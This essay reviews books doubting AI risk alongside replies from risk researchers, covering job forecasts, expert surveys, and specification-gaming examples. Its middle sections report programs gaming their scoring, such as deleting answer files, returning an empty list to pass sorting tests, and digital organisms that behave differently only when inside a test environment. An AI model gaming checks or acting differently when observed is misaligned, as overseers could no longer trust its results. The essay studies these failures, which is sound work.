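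The word "technically" is essential to the forecast. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee's forthcoming book, 'AI Superpowers'*, McGregor guessed that reviews would focus on the 40% to 50% figure, and thought it important to point out this qualifier. Lee stressed that he was not forecasting 40% or 50% unemployment, but he was not always so careful when he spoke. According to Fortune (2024), he said in 2017 that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs". He told IEEE Spectrum that about half of the world's jobs were in danger, and that the only debatable point was whether this would take fifteen, twenty or thirty years.

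Even his lower figures were alarming, given that American unemployment peaked at 24.9% in 1933. Lee did not think new kinds of work would appear soon enough to prevent similar unemployment. He argued that earlier technologies such as electricity had taken a century or more to spread, which gave people time to invent new jobs, whereas AI would take about a generation. He also thought cheap labor would not protect poor countries, because machines could undercut it.

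### The jobs he thought were safe

Lee sorted jobs by asking how much they depend on dealing with people. For office work he also asked whether it calls for creativity and strategy or only for getting the best result on some measurable goal. For physical work he asked whether it takes dexterity in unpredictable surroundings. The answers gave him four zones:

- In the danger zone, people do routine work with little human contact. Telemarketers, dishwashers, fruit pickers and assembly-line inspectors belong here.
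- In the "human veneer", AI does most of the work behind the scenes and a few employees deal with the customers.
- In the "slow creep", the work is not very social but is still too creative or too physically awkward for machines, which will take it over gradually.
- In the safe zone, the work needs human contact together with judgment or dexterity. He put psychiatrists, social workers and people who care for the elderly here.

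Lee's view of deep learning led him to doubt that AI could do creative work. Because people have to supply the goal, he said, AI "won't invent a new drug" and can't invent a new style of painting. Two years later he praised companies he had invested in that used deep learning and "generative chemistry" to make the search for new drugs three or four times faster. People still chose the goal, but AI was doing part of the creative work.

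Lee and Robert Klitzman of Columbia University argued about psychiatry at the Council on Foreign Relations. Klitzman pointed out that developers were already making counseling apps. Lee thought some shy or private people might prefer them, but he doubted that a machine could do the work well, since a computer can't easily measure whether it has put a paranoid person at ease. He also thought many people would refuse such treatment even if it worked. He hedged on how long jobs like psychiatry would last, saying they would be a good stopgap for a couple of decades, "if not permanent".

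### Paying people to care for each other

People in Silicon Valley usually proposed retraining workers, shortening their hours, or redistributing money through a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen without conditions. Lee thought the first two were useful but not enough in the long run. He called a basic income a painkiller. Most people see their job as their contribution to the world, and he feared that if the government gave them money instead, many would become depressed, and suicide and addiction would increase.

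Lee used to work a hundred hours a week and got up twice a night to answer email. In 2013 his doctors told him he had advanced lymphoma, and he realized that if he had a hundred days left, he would want to spend them with the people he loved. After he recovered, he concluded that society should pay for the kind of attention his family had given him.

Lee proposed a "social investment stipend", a decent government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. McGregor reports that Lee would pay for it with heavy taxes on the companies and individuals who get rich from AI. Private employers would also need more carers. In Lee's clinic of the future, AI makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and a person with about four years of training listens to the patient and explains the result. Clinics would need more staff because patients who now get five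 minutes with a doctor would get much longer.

The plan fits his diagnosis well because it gives people a role as well as an income. It would work best in the US and China, which he expected to collect most of the profits. Lee warned that other nations would be left "to pick up the scraps", and a government with no AI giants to tax would struggle to pay a stipend.

### The jobs forecast after eight years

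The fifteen years run until 2033. So far the American evidence shows nothing close to a depression. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update of their research on AI and employment under a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They did find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

One might expect this pattern if employers were using AI for work they once gave to beginners, and that would be an early sign that Lee was right. But the gap between the two groups could have another cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young people in computing even without AI. The comparison also covers only one age group in one set of jobs, while Lee's forecast was about nearly half the workforce.

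Lee's allowance for inertia looks sound. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. That growth is quick, but roughly four in five firms were still not using AI. The figures measure firms rather than workers, so a firm that has replaced a whole department counts the same as one that drafts its emails with a chatbot.

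None of this directly tests the claim that 40% to 50% of jobs would be technically replaceable. A direct test would check whether machines could do a representative set of jobs in 2033 at an acceptable cost. Many of the jobs that Lee thought most exposed involve driving, washing dishes or picking fruit, so the answer depends on robots as well as on language models. Lee has also moved the date later. Strickland, in *AI's Threats to Jobs and Human Happiness Are Real*, reports a subsequent interview in which he expected disruption over "the coming 15 to 20 years".

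His estimate of net unemployment, between 10% and 25%, is a better test because governments already measure unemployment and everyone would notice a rise of that size. The estimate could be wrong even if the technical forecast is right, since machines might be able to do half of American jobs by 2033 while employers, customers and regulators keep people in most of them.

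## Janelle Shane: comic failures and what they are evidence of

Kai-Fu Lee worried about what would happen to workers if AI did its job well. Janelle Shane wrote mostly about AI doing its job badly. She is an optics researcher who has run a humor blog, AI Weirdness, since 2016, and her book takes its title from a pickup line that a neural network composed. An extract from the introduction in Outlook Business lists her five principles of AI weirdness:

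1. The danger comes from AI that isn't smart enough, rather than from AI that is too smart.
2. AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm.
3. It doesn't really understand the problem people want it to solve.
4. It will still do exactly what they tell it to do, or at least try.
5. It will take the path of least resistance.

Shane's claims about brainpower and understanding are about what AI can't do. Her claim about the path of least resistance implies some ability, because a program has to be fairly good at searching to find an easy path that its designers missed.

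Shane, in *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, says that stories about AI killing everyone assume critical thinking and a humanlike understanding of the world, which AI won't have "for the foreseeable future". She cites the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. In her 2019 TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, she said existing AI had about the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee.

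### Why she used jokes

To teach a network to tell knock-knock jokes, Shane gave it a collection of them and let it guess. It first produced random letters, and soon mostly k's and spaces. Within minutes it had learned to open with "Knock Knock" and "Who's There?", but then it got stuck on a joke about a cow with no lips and ended joke after joke with "ooo ooo ooooooo". It eventually produced one working pun, on the name Alec ("Alec-Knock Knock jokes"). Shane credited this to luck, since the collection was far too small to teach a program English.

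Shane used such experiments to find out what a network had learned. The rules it learns are spread across its internal connections and are very hard to read, so its output is often the best clue. She argues that a network makes the same sorts of mistakes with jokes as with fingerprints or medical images, but anyone can see when a joke has no punchline. Another example is the recipe for "clam frosting". According to the review in Physics World (2020), the network had a short memory and no longer retained the first ingredients by the time it reached the last.

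Shane's examples are good evidence of how a system fails, but not of how often, because she chose the funniest results and deliberately gave networks tasks outside their usual range.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

Some of Shane's best stories are about programs that worked very well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 firsthand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers whose programs had surprised them. Shane recommends the paper and retells several of its stories in her blog post *When algorithms surprise us*.

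The researchers in these stories used digital evolution. They scored a population of candidate programs or designs with a formula called a fitness function, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated the process. They chose the formula but didn't specify how a candidate should score well.

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen ended a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin with a tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board, where five in a row won. Most students submitted search programs, which look ahead through possible moves. One entry, an evolved neural network, unexpectedly opened with a move very far away on the board.

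The network could select such a distant square because an exponential function converted its internal signals into coordinates. If the function is *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, for example, a signal of 20 becomes a coordinate of about 485 million. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network had no information about its opponents' memory, but networks that made the distant move won a lot of games, so the evolutionary algorithm kept them.

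GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, also works by evolution. It changes the faulty code and favors the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, using tests that checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

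A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the next one. An empty list can't break this rule, so it passed the tests. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, but a human programmer would have taken that for granted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the scoring function, every candidate then received a perfect score.

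Correcting the score can open a new loophole. A researcher named Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that jumped, and scored them on how high their center of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. They scored almost ten times better without jumping. But Lehman and colleagues report that the people using GenProg eventually got working programs by revising the scores or forbidding certain behavior.

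### The same stories as warnings

Safety researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples, including cases from the evolution paper. The list had 30 entries when it appeared in April 2018 and around 60 two years later. People who hear about one loophole tend to say the programmer should have closed it, which is less convincing when there are many examples.

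One well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). A program learned to steer a boat in the racing game *Coast Runners*, where it earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but it went around in circles and kept hitting the same blocks. In another case, a robot arm was learning to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

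Neither collection can show how common the problem is, because people submit the stories that surprised them and nobody counts the experiments in which a program did what its designers wanted. However, Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

### Would a more able program do it less or more?

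The clam frosting recipe and the distant tic-tac-toe move both look stupid, but they are different kinds of failure. The recipe network couldn't do its task, whereas the tic-tac-toe network did very well at a task nobody had meant to give it.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the failure would become rarer or more common if the program got better at scoring well, with the same objective and training data. It can become more common because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

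| Failure | What earns a high score | Effect of a more able program |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled knock-knock jokes | Matching the text of real jokes | Rarer |
| Clam frosting | Resembling real recipes | Rarer, because it would remember the earlier ingredients |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Winning | More common, because more programs would find it |
| Amazon's résumé sorter, which marked down women | Agreeing with past hiring decisions | More common, if those decisions were biased |
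| Video recommendations that promote conspiracy theories | Clicks and views | More common, if such videos attract viewers |

Later events support the test in the case of Shane's text-generation jokes. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she says she loved the garbled text of the early networks and that it is "almost a shame" that newer ones write so coherently.

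The test also gives a different answer from Shane's in one case. In her TED talk, she described asking a network for new paint colors and getting terrible names. She said it had "technically" done what she asked, which was to imitate the letter combinations in a list of real names. But one of her networks named a warm pink "Stanky Bean", and manufacturers rarely use names like that. A better imitator would produce fewer of them, so the network was failing at the task Shane had set.

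The empty list is harder to classify. A correct sorting program would also have passed every test, so a more able version of GenProg could have got full marks either by sorting the list or by producing an empty one, and the tests would not have favored sorting. Greater ability makes cheating more likely when cheating scores higher than playing as intended. In the Atari game Q\*bert, for example, a program from the University of Freiburg found a bug that made the platforms blink and the points rise rapidly, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

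Greater ability might not help much with misleading data either. A team at Stanford trained a network to recognize skin cancer, but many of the tumors in the training photographs had a ruler beside them for scale, and the network learned to detect rulers. The team needed different photographs more than a better network, because nothing in the training would have taught a better network to ignore a clue that worked, as with the blurred backgrounds in Mitchell's story.

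*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar distinction between robustness and specification problems. It describes small simulated worlds in which a program pursues a visible reward while a hidden performance function measures whether it behaves as its designers intended. If the reward and the performance function disagree, the designers have specified the wrong objective. If the two agree and the program still fails, for instance because conditions have changed since training, the program isn't robust. The ruler detector fits better under robustness, since the labels on the photographs were correct.

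### What Shane says about objectives

The failures of ability that Shane describes are good evidence against trusting the systems that produced them. They also support the view she shared with Mitchell and Lee that general AI was not close in 2019. They are much weaker evidence about later machines, because this kind of failure becomes rarer as machines improve.

The programs that succeeded at the wrong objective support a different conclusion, that people often fail to state what they want and that a better program won't necessarily make up for it. Russell illustrated this part of the case for AI risk with King Midas. But the programs in these stories were tiny, and none tried to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Nobody had told them in words what to do, so Pinker could fairly say that they had no request to understand. Whether understanding would have helped has to be tested on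 more capable systems, and specification gaming has continued in the language models of 2025 and 2026.

One of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' paper resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, although it involved no planning. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs. The organisms could speed up their reproduction by performing certain tasks, and they evolved to perform these only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the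 problem by tracking reproduction rates down each family line and deleting any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

Shane's view of objectives is close to Russell's. She told her TED audience that the danger of AI is that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do", not that it will rebel, and that the trick is to set up the problem so that what we ask for is what we want. In the book, she imagines a company that sells software for choosing job candidates. The company thinks its program identifies the best people, but it has trained the program to find those who most resemble the people managers liked in the past. If those managers were biased, Shane writes, "perfect success" would mean copying their decisions "flaws and all".

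This fits poorly with her first principle, that the danger comes from AI not being smart enough. A smarter program would copy the managers more faithfully. If Shane answered that it would also understand what the company really wanted, she would leave the same gap as Pinker and Davis, between knowing what people want and doing it. Later in the book, according to Derek Sivers's reading notes, she remarks that many kinds of crime and fraud "could be thought of as reward function hacking". Fraud is an example of that gap, because people who commit it usually know what the rules are for.

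*When algorithms surprise us* ends with a joking argument for calm. Shane writes that killing all humans is really hard, so if baking a delicious cake also solves the problem and is easier, machine learning will choose the cake. This is reassuring only as long as the harmful solution is harder, which depends partly on how capable the machine is. Even in 2018 the harmful solution was sometimes easier. Shane's post includes an algorithm that had to bring planes to a stop as they landed on an aircraft carrier, using as little force as possible. It found that an enormous force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator recorded almost no force and gave it a perfect score. A real pilot would have died, and Shane called it "one of the more chilling examples".

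## How the books described the people who warned of AI

Shane thought that frightening stories about AI assume a machine with humanlike understanding. She was right about Bostrom, whose most worrying machine understands people well enough to deceive them. The other four books also describe what risk proponents believe, with mixed accuracy. Their mistakes matter because even a good argument against a view nobody holds doesn't address what the proponents actually believe.

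### Will to power, pure intellect and God

Pinker calls the feared disaster the "Robopocalypse" and traces it to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of all creatures on one ladder, and to "a Nietzschean will to power". The second charge is wrong about both Bostrom and Russell. In a 2016 article with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Russell said that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They traced it to deploying a process more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives, with results that nobody can predict and that may be irreversible. Bostrom's machine likewise acquires resources because they help it achieve whatever goal it already has.

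Pinker may have heard the difference between a machine's final and instrumental goals explained before his book came out. Haggstrom (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalls explaining it during a panel discussion with him in Brussels in October 2017. By his account, Pinker made a mistake a few minutes later that the explanation should have prevented. This is one participant's memory. The book was also only four months from publication, so Pinker may not have had time to change it.

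Pinker gives a much better description of the other danger, a machine that takes its instructions literally. His examples of the flooded town and the smiley faces fairly represent those that risk proponents used. But he claims that the "existential guardians" discovered this danger only when evil robots began to seem "too kitschy to take seriously". The dates don't support this, since Wiener warned about badly chosen purposes in 1960 and Bostrom's paperclip story dates from 2003.

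Pinker also writes that, in the feared scenario, people are powerless from the moment someone turns the machine on. But in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the machine starts out weak and behaves helpfully for a long time. Bostrom also did not think such a machine was about to arrive. Russell and Dafoe quote his statement that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. Pinker's portrait is partly accurate, since he knew the stories but was wrong about the motives behind them and about their history.

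Mitchell's portrait is also partly accurate. Her "superintelligentsia" imagine a pure intellect, free of human emotions and limits. Bostrom did think such a mind was possible, and his orthogonality thesis is almost a direct statement of that view. But Mitchell added that this mind would lack common sense, which conflicts with his definition of superintelligence because the definition includes social skills. Bostrom's machine would know what people want but have no reason to care. Mitchell did disagree with him, though not quite in the way she described, because she thought nothing could understand people so well without sharing some of their values.

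Davis said that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and, to some extent, Russell think the smart "get to be God." This exaggerates Bostrom's view that a superintelligence might gain control of the world, chiefly if it had no serious rival. It misrepresents Russell's view, because the danger he and Dafoe describe requires only a machine that people can't correct in time, and such a machine could be far from omnipotent.

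Lee sorts the people who expect superintelligence into "utopians" and "dystopians". He fairly describes the dystopians' fear, which is of a machine that harms people while pursuing a goal they gave it, rather than one that turns evil. The sorting works less well, because Bostrom belongs in both groups. Russell and Dafoe quote his prediction that if people succeed in controlling AI, the result will be "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". He also published a "Letter from Utopia", in which a being from the far future describes its extraordinary happiness. People who expect that much from the future have an unusually strong reason to worry about losing it. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, makes the same objection to Pinker's contrast between optimists and pessimists.

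### The bridge quotation

Near the end of his pages on AI, Pinker quotes Russell to support his comparison between AI and other technologies. Russell had remarked that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is simply what building a bridge means. Pinker adds that beneficial AI is likewise simply AI.

The remark fits Russell's own view at least as well. It describes what engineers should take for granted, and Russell did not think AI researchers had reached that point. He and Dafoe wrote that "we still have not solved" the problem Wiener raised in 1960.

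Pinker made a plainer mistake elsewhere in the chapter when he listed Russell among "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. In 2016, more than a year before the book came out, Russell and Dafoe had published an article whose title begins "Yes, We Are Worried".

Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, had written a long critique in 2018 that goes through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence. A shorter version appeared in Salon in January 2019. Torres had emailed several of the people Pinker cited, and Russell replied that he had seen the passage and agreed it was "an incorrect characterization". Torres had other complaints too:

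- Pinker quoted "the engineer Eric Zencey" on the seduction of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey was a political economist, and Pinker had taken the line from a magazine article that gave no source for it. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context", because he did believe that an ecological disaster was coming.
- Pinker quoted a *New York Times* article which said that grim facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude "humanity is screwed". The writer, Kai Bird, was reviewing a book about nuclear weapons and told Torres he did not mean that Armageddon was inevitable.
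- Pinker cited a book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce when he suggested that people could survive a disaster by growing food under lights powered by nuclear fusion. Denkenberger said that he and Pearce had discussed only existing technology, and they had rejected growing food under electric lights as too expensive.
- Torres counted at least 45 of the AGI projects that Pinker had not heard of, including one at Harvard, where he taught.

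Pinker replied in his email to Jerry Coyne that the quotations were "apt sayings", not summaries of evidence or "even attributions of positions", and that he could just as easily have used his own words. He had corresponded with Zencey, who agreed that he had cautioned against the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking but added that being seductive didn't make it wrong. Pinker pointed out that Russell had also written "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker thought these were reasons the fears had been ill-conceived in the first place.

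This is a good defense of the Zencey quotation, which Pinker had used to say that thoughts of doom are seductive, since Zencey thought so too. It is a weaker defense of the line from Bird, because readers would assume that Bird was talking about humanity's prospects in general. It does not work for Russell at all. Including him in a list of experts who are skeptical about a danger implies that he was skeptical too, and he held the opposite position. His reasons for optimism don't change this, because people who propose safeguards usually think there is something to guard against. He and Dafoe had made a similar point about nuclear engineers, who can study meltdowns without denying the benefits of cheap electricity.

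However, Pinker was right that Torres had done little to answer his arguments. The Salon article says Pinker's criticisms of the AI scenarios "completely miss the mark", but mostly supports this with the opinions of other people who study the risk. One of them, Seth Baum, used Pinker's remarks in an academic paper as examples of misinformation. Russell doesn't belong on Pinker's list, and the bridge remark can't be used as an endorsement, but neither point shows that a brilliant machine could still ruin the world by misunderstanding a request.

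The argument soon became personal. Torres had ended the January article by inviting readers to look for further errors, "or perhaps intentionally concealed" ones. Pinker wrote that his book posed an existential threat to Torres's career. Michael Shermer, the founding editor of Skeptic magazine, compared Torres to a cockroach on Twitter. Torres returned to the dispute in October in *Steven Pinker, Sam Harris and the epidemic of annoying white male intellectuals* (2019) and suggested that a generous teacher might have given the chapter a C. There, Torres mixed the correction about Russell with accusations against Pinker's friends that were unrelated to AI. Torres also quoted a calmer critic, the podcast host Julia Galef, who wrote that it was bad that Pinker "got this fact wrong and won't admit it".

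Some readers who agreed with Torres about AI thought the tone hurt the case. On a forum for effective altruists, one called Pinker's chapter an extremely bad part of an otherwise excellent book, but wanted a short, temperate reply that began with the mistake about Russell. Another admired the long critique's research but found it too unfriendly to persuade the public. Haggstrom recommended the Salon article as a must-read, but a commenter on his blog noticed that readers mostly took Pinker's side and warned that such pieces could easily "backfire". In a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell himself complained directly to Pinker about straw men.

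### Were most experts unworried?

Russell was one name on a list, but Pinker had also claimed that most AI experts "aren't losing sleep" over the danger. In his email to Coyne, he went further and said that most AI researchers dismiss the danger and that the book gives the results of a survey.

That survey is most likely the one reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), because the worst outcome it listed was "existential catastrophe", the phrase Pinker quotes. It asked researchers how good or bad AI's overall effect on humanity would be, in addition to the questions about dates that Bostrom drew on in his own book.

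One group in the survey came from the hundred most cited AI researchers. According to Russell and Dafoe, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The figure combines ordinary harm with catastrophe, and people who give it can still expect things to turn out well, but such a group is hard to describe as dismissing the danger. Etzioni published his rival poll under a headline denying that experts saw a threat, though the poll asked only about timing.

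AI Impacts has since surveyed larger groups of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. In its first survey, in 2016, before Pinker's book came out, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

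AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives the details. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median answer to the same question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

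Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner. In 2016 the survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey, that date was 2042. But the date for automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. The 56-year gap between such similar questions is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single number, including the 10%.

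Critics have also objected to the survey's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that AI Impacts' framing of its extinction questions skewed the results. Some people also believed that only a handful of respondents had answered those questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey randomly assigned people to different versions, and at least 95% answered some version of each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction.

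The low response rate is a more serious problem. If worried researchers were more willing to fill in the survey, the results overstate how worried the field is. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend answered nearly the same question, and their median was between 40% and 60%. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, so the comparison shows only that the choice of who answers can greatly change the result. Portfolio also notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used.

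Even the people who responded disagreed widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers in the December 2024 survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". Skeptics and risk proponents can both find respected researchers who share their view, but neither group can claim a consensus.

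Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still want a more cautious policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

The best evidence for Pinker's milder claim comes from a different kind of survey, one that asked an open question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But an open question shows what researchers think of first. A researcher could name misinformation and still, if asked, put the chance of human extinction at 10%. So Pinker may have been right that most experts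 were not very worried, but the surveys give him little support for saying that most of them dismissed the danger.

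## How risk proponents answered

Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell debated for nearly two hours on a podcast in June 2020. The transcript, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), is more useful than most of the written replies because each man had to answer the other's objections. Russell had already replied to a range of critics in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he wrote that reasonable objections might exist but he had "yet to see" one.

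### Smarter without a single scale

Pinker said that many discussions of superintelligence would read the same if the word were replaced with "magic." He still did not see intelligence as a single power that increases from squirrels to people and beyond.

Russell agreed that intelligence has no single scale, but said the danger doesn't depend on one. A chimpanzee that has learned what digits are can memorize a twenty-digit telephone number more easily than a person can, yet chimpanzees still don't have much of a chance against humans. Slate Star Codex reports that Russell had used the same example in his book against Kevin Kelly, who thought the phrase "smarter than humans" was meaningless.

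Russell then described general ability without using a scale. He started from Go, where machines already make better decisions than people, and listed what makes Go easier than ordinary life:

- The player can see everything that matters.
- The player knows all the rules.
- There are a couple of hundred legal moves at a time, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. A person has about 600 muscles, can move each several times a second and makes plans that last for years, which adds up to trillions of small actions.

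AI researchers try to remove such restrictions without making the decisions worse. If they removed every restriction, the resulting machine would make better decisions than people in the real world. Russell called this conceivable but not necessarily plausible. He compared a human general facing such a machine to the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War, which could not react as fast as the American forces.

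Pinker answered that the comparison assumes a smarter machine will compete with us. That is a fair objection to the example of the general, who has an enemy by definition. But Russell was trying to show that "smarter" can have a practical meaning, which it can whether or not the machine is hostile.

Rob Bensinger had made a similar reply to Ernest Davis in 2015, on the website of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Davis had accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as one quantity. Bensinger quoted Bostrom's remark that if a machine somehow had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. He also preferred a version of the intelligence explosion from the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. In this version, people might build a system that programs better than they do, and that system might build an even better programmer. If skill at programming tends to bring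 other reasoning skills with it, those will improve too. Bensinger acknowledged that the improvements might keep stalling, or that the other skills might lag behind.

Davis had also written that running faster only saves time. Bensinger replied that saving time is a huge advantage. A machine scientist that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The millionfold figure comes from comparing the physical limits of computers and neurons, not from any actual design. Bensinger admitted that if a discovery required a particle accelerator, building the accelerator might take longer than the thinking. Pinker made much the same point about experiments.

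### Many goals, one ranking

Pinker repeated his charge that the paperclip stories are self-refuting. He said that even simple products are designed with more than one goal. A car is for getting from A to B, but engineers also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a very powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but thought it would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

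Russell called the number of goals a red herring. To choose between two plans, a machine that has to consider speed, cost and safety needs a rule for how much of one to trade for another. A consistent rule ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst, and the machine aims for the best one it can reach. A machine with a single goal also has such a ranking. In both cases, it matters whether people would rank the outcomes the same way, including outcomes nobody has thought about.

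Russell doubted that anyone could guarantee this. He said an objective with a thousand terms would probably leave out a million others. The color of the sky isn't on any list of human values, because nobody is discussing whether to change it. But many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker replied that all the scare stories still involved a single goal, and that no system has zero risk. He also rejected the argument that because extinction would be infinitely bad, we should worry about any disaster, however unlikely. By that reasoning, he said, we should prepare for "toxic killer gerbils". Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea.

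Pinker's example of the car fits Russell's argument rather well. Manufacturers sold cars for decades before they fitted catalytic converters, because the early designers, who weren't idiots, had not treated clean air as part of their job. The industry eventually corrected this important omission, which supports Pinker's confidence in gradual engineering.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a general reason to expect such omissions. People routinely leave things out of contracts because covering every case would be impossible or too expensive, and they often expect a third party such as a judge to fill the gaps later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that even competent designers will write incomplete objectives for AI, for similar reasons.

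### What happens to the things left out

Russell's most important claim was that a machine will typically push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. For example, suppose a machine divides ten units of water between a town's farms, which get *x*, and its homes, which get *y*. The true value to the town is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of water helps less than the one before. But the designers gave the machine the objective √*x*, which counts only the farms.

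| Farms (*x*) | Homes (*y*) | Machine's score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The machine starts with two units of water for the farms and eight for the homes. Moving water to the farms helps at first, because they were short of it, and the town does best with an even split. But the machine can still raise its score past that point, so it continues. Once the farms have more than eight units, the town is worse off than at the start. Moving the last unit raises the score by only 0.16 and leaves the town 0.84 worse off overall. None of this requires hostility toward the homes, and the machine might even have accurate information that they are dry.

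Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several things and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. The model makes three main assumptions:

- More of each thing is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.
- The robot optimizes its objective as far as it can.
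- Nobody changes the objective along the way.

If the robot settles into a final state under these assumptions, everything the objective left out will be at its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster. In the water example, the town loses about a quarter of its original value and can't lose more, because the homes' water supply can't fall below zero. Their proof that the person's losses can grow without limit requires two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one of the omitted things must be able to fall far enough to outweigh any gains.

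They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four the objective includes.

The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) doesn't show that real systems meet the conditions it assumes. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, the reviewers were mostly positive but questioned how far the results applied to real-world settings.

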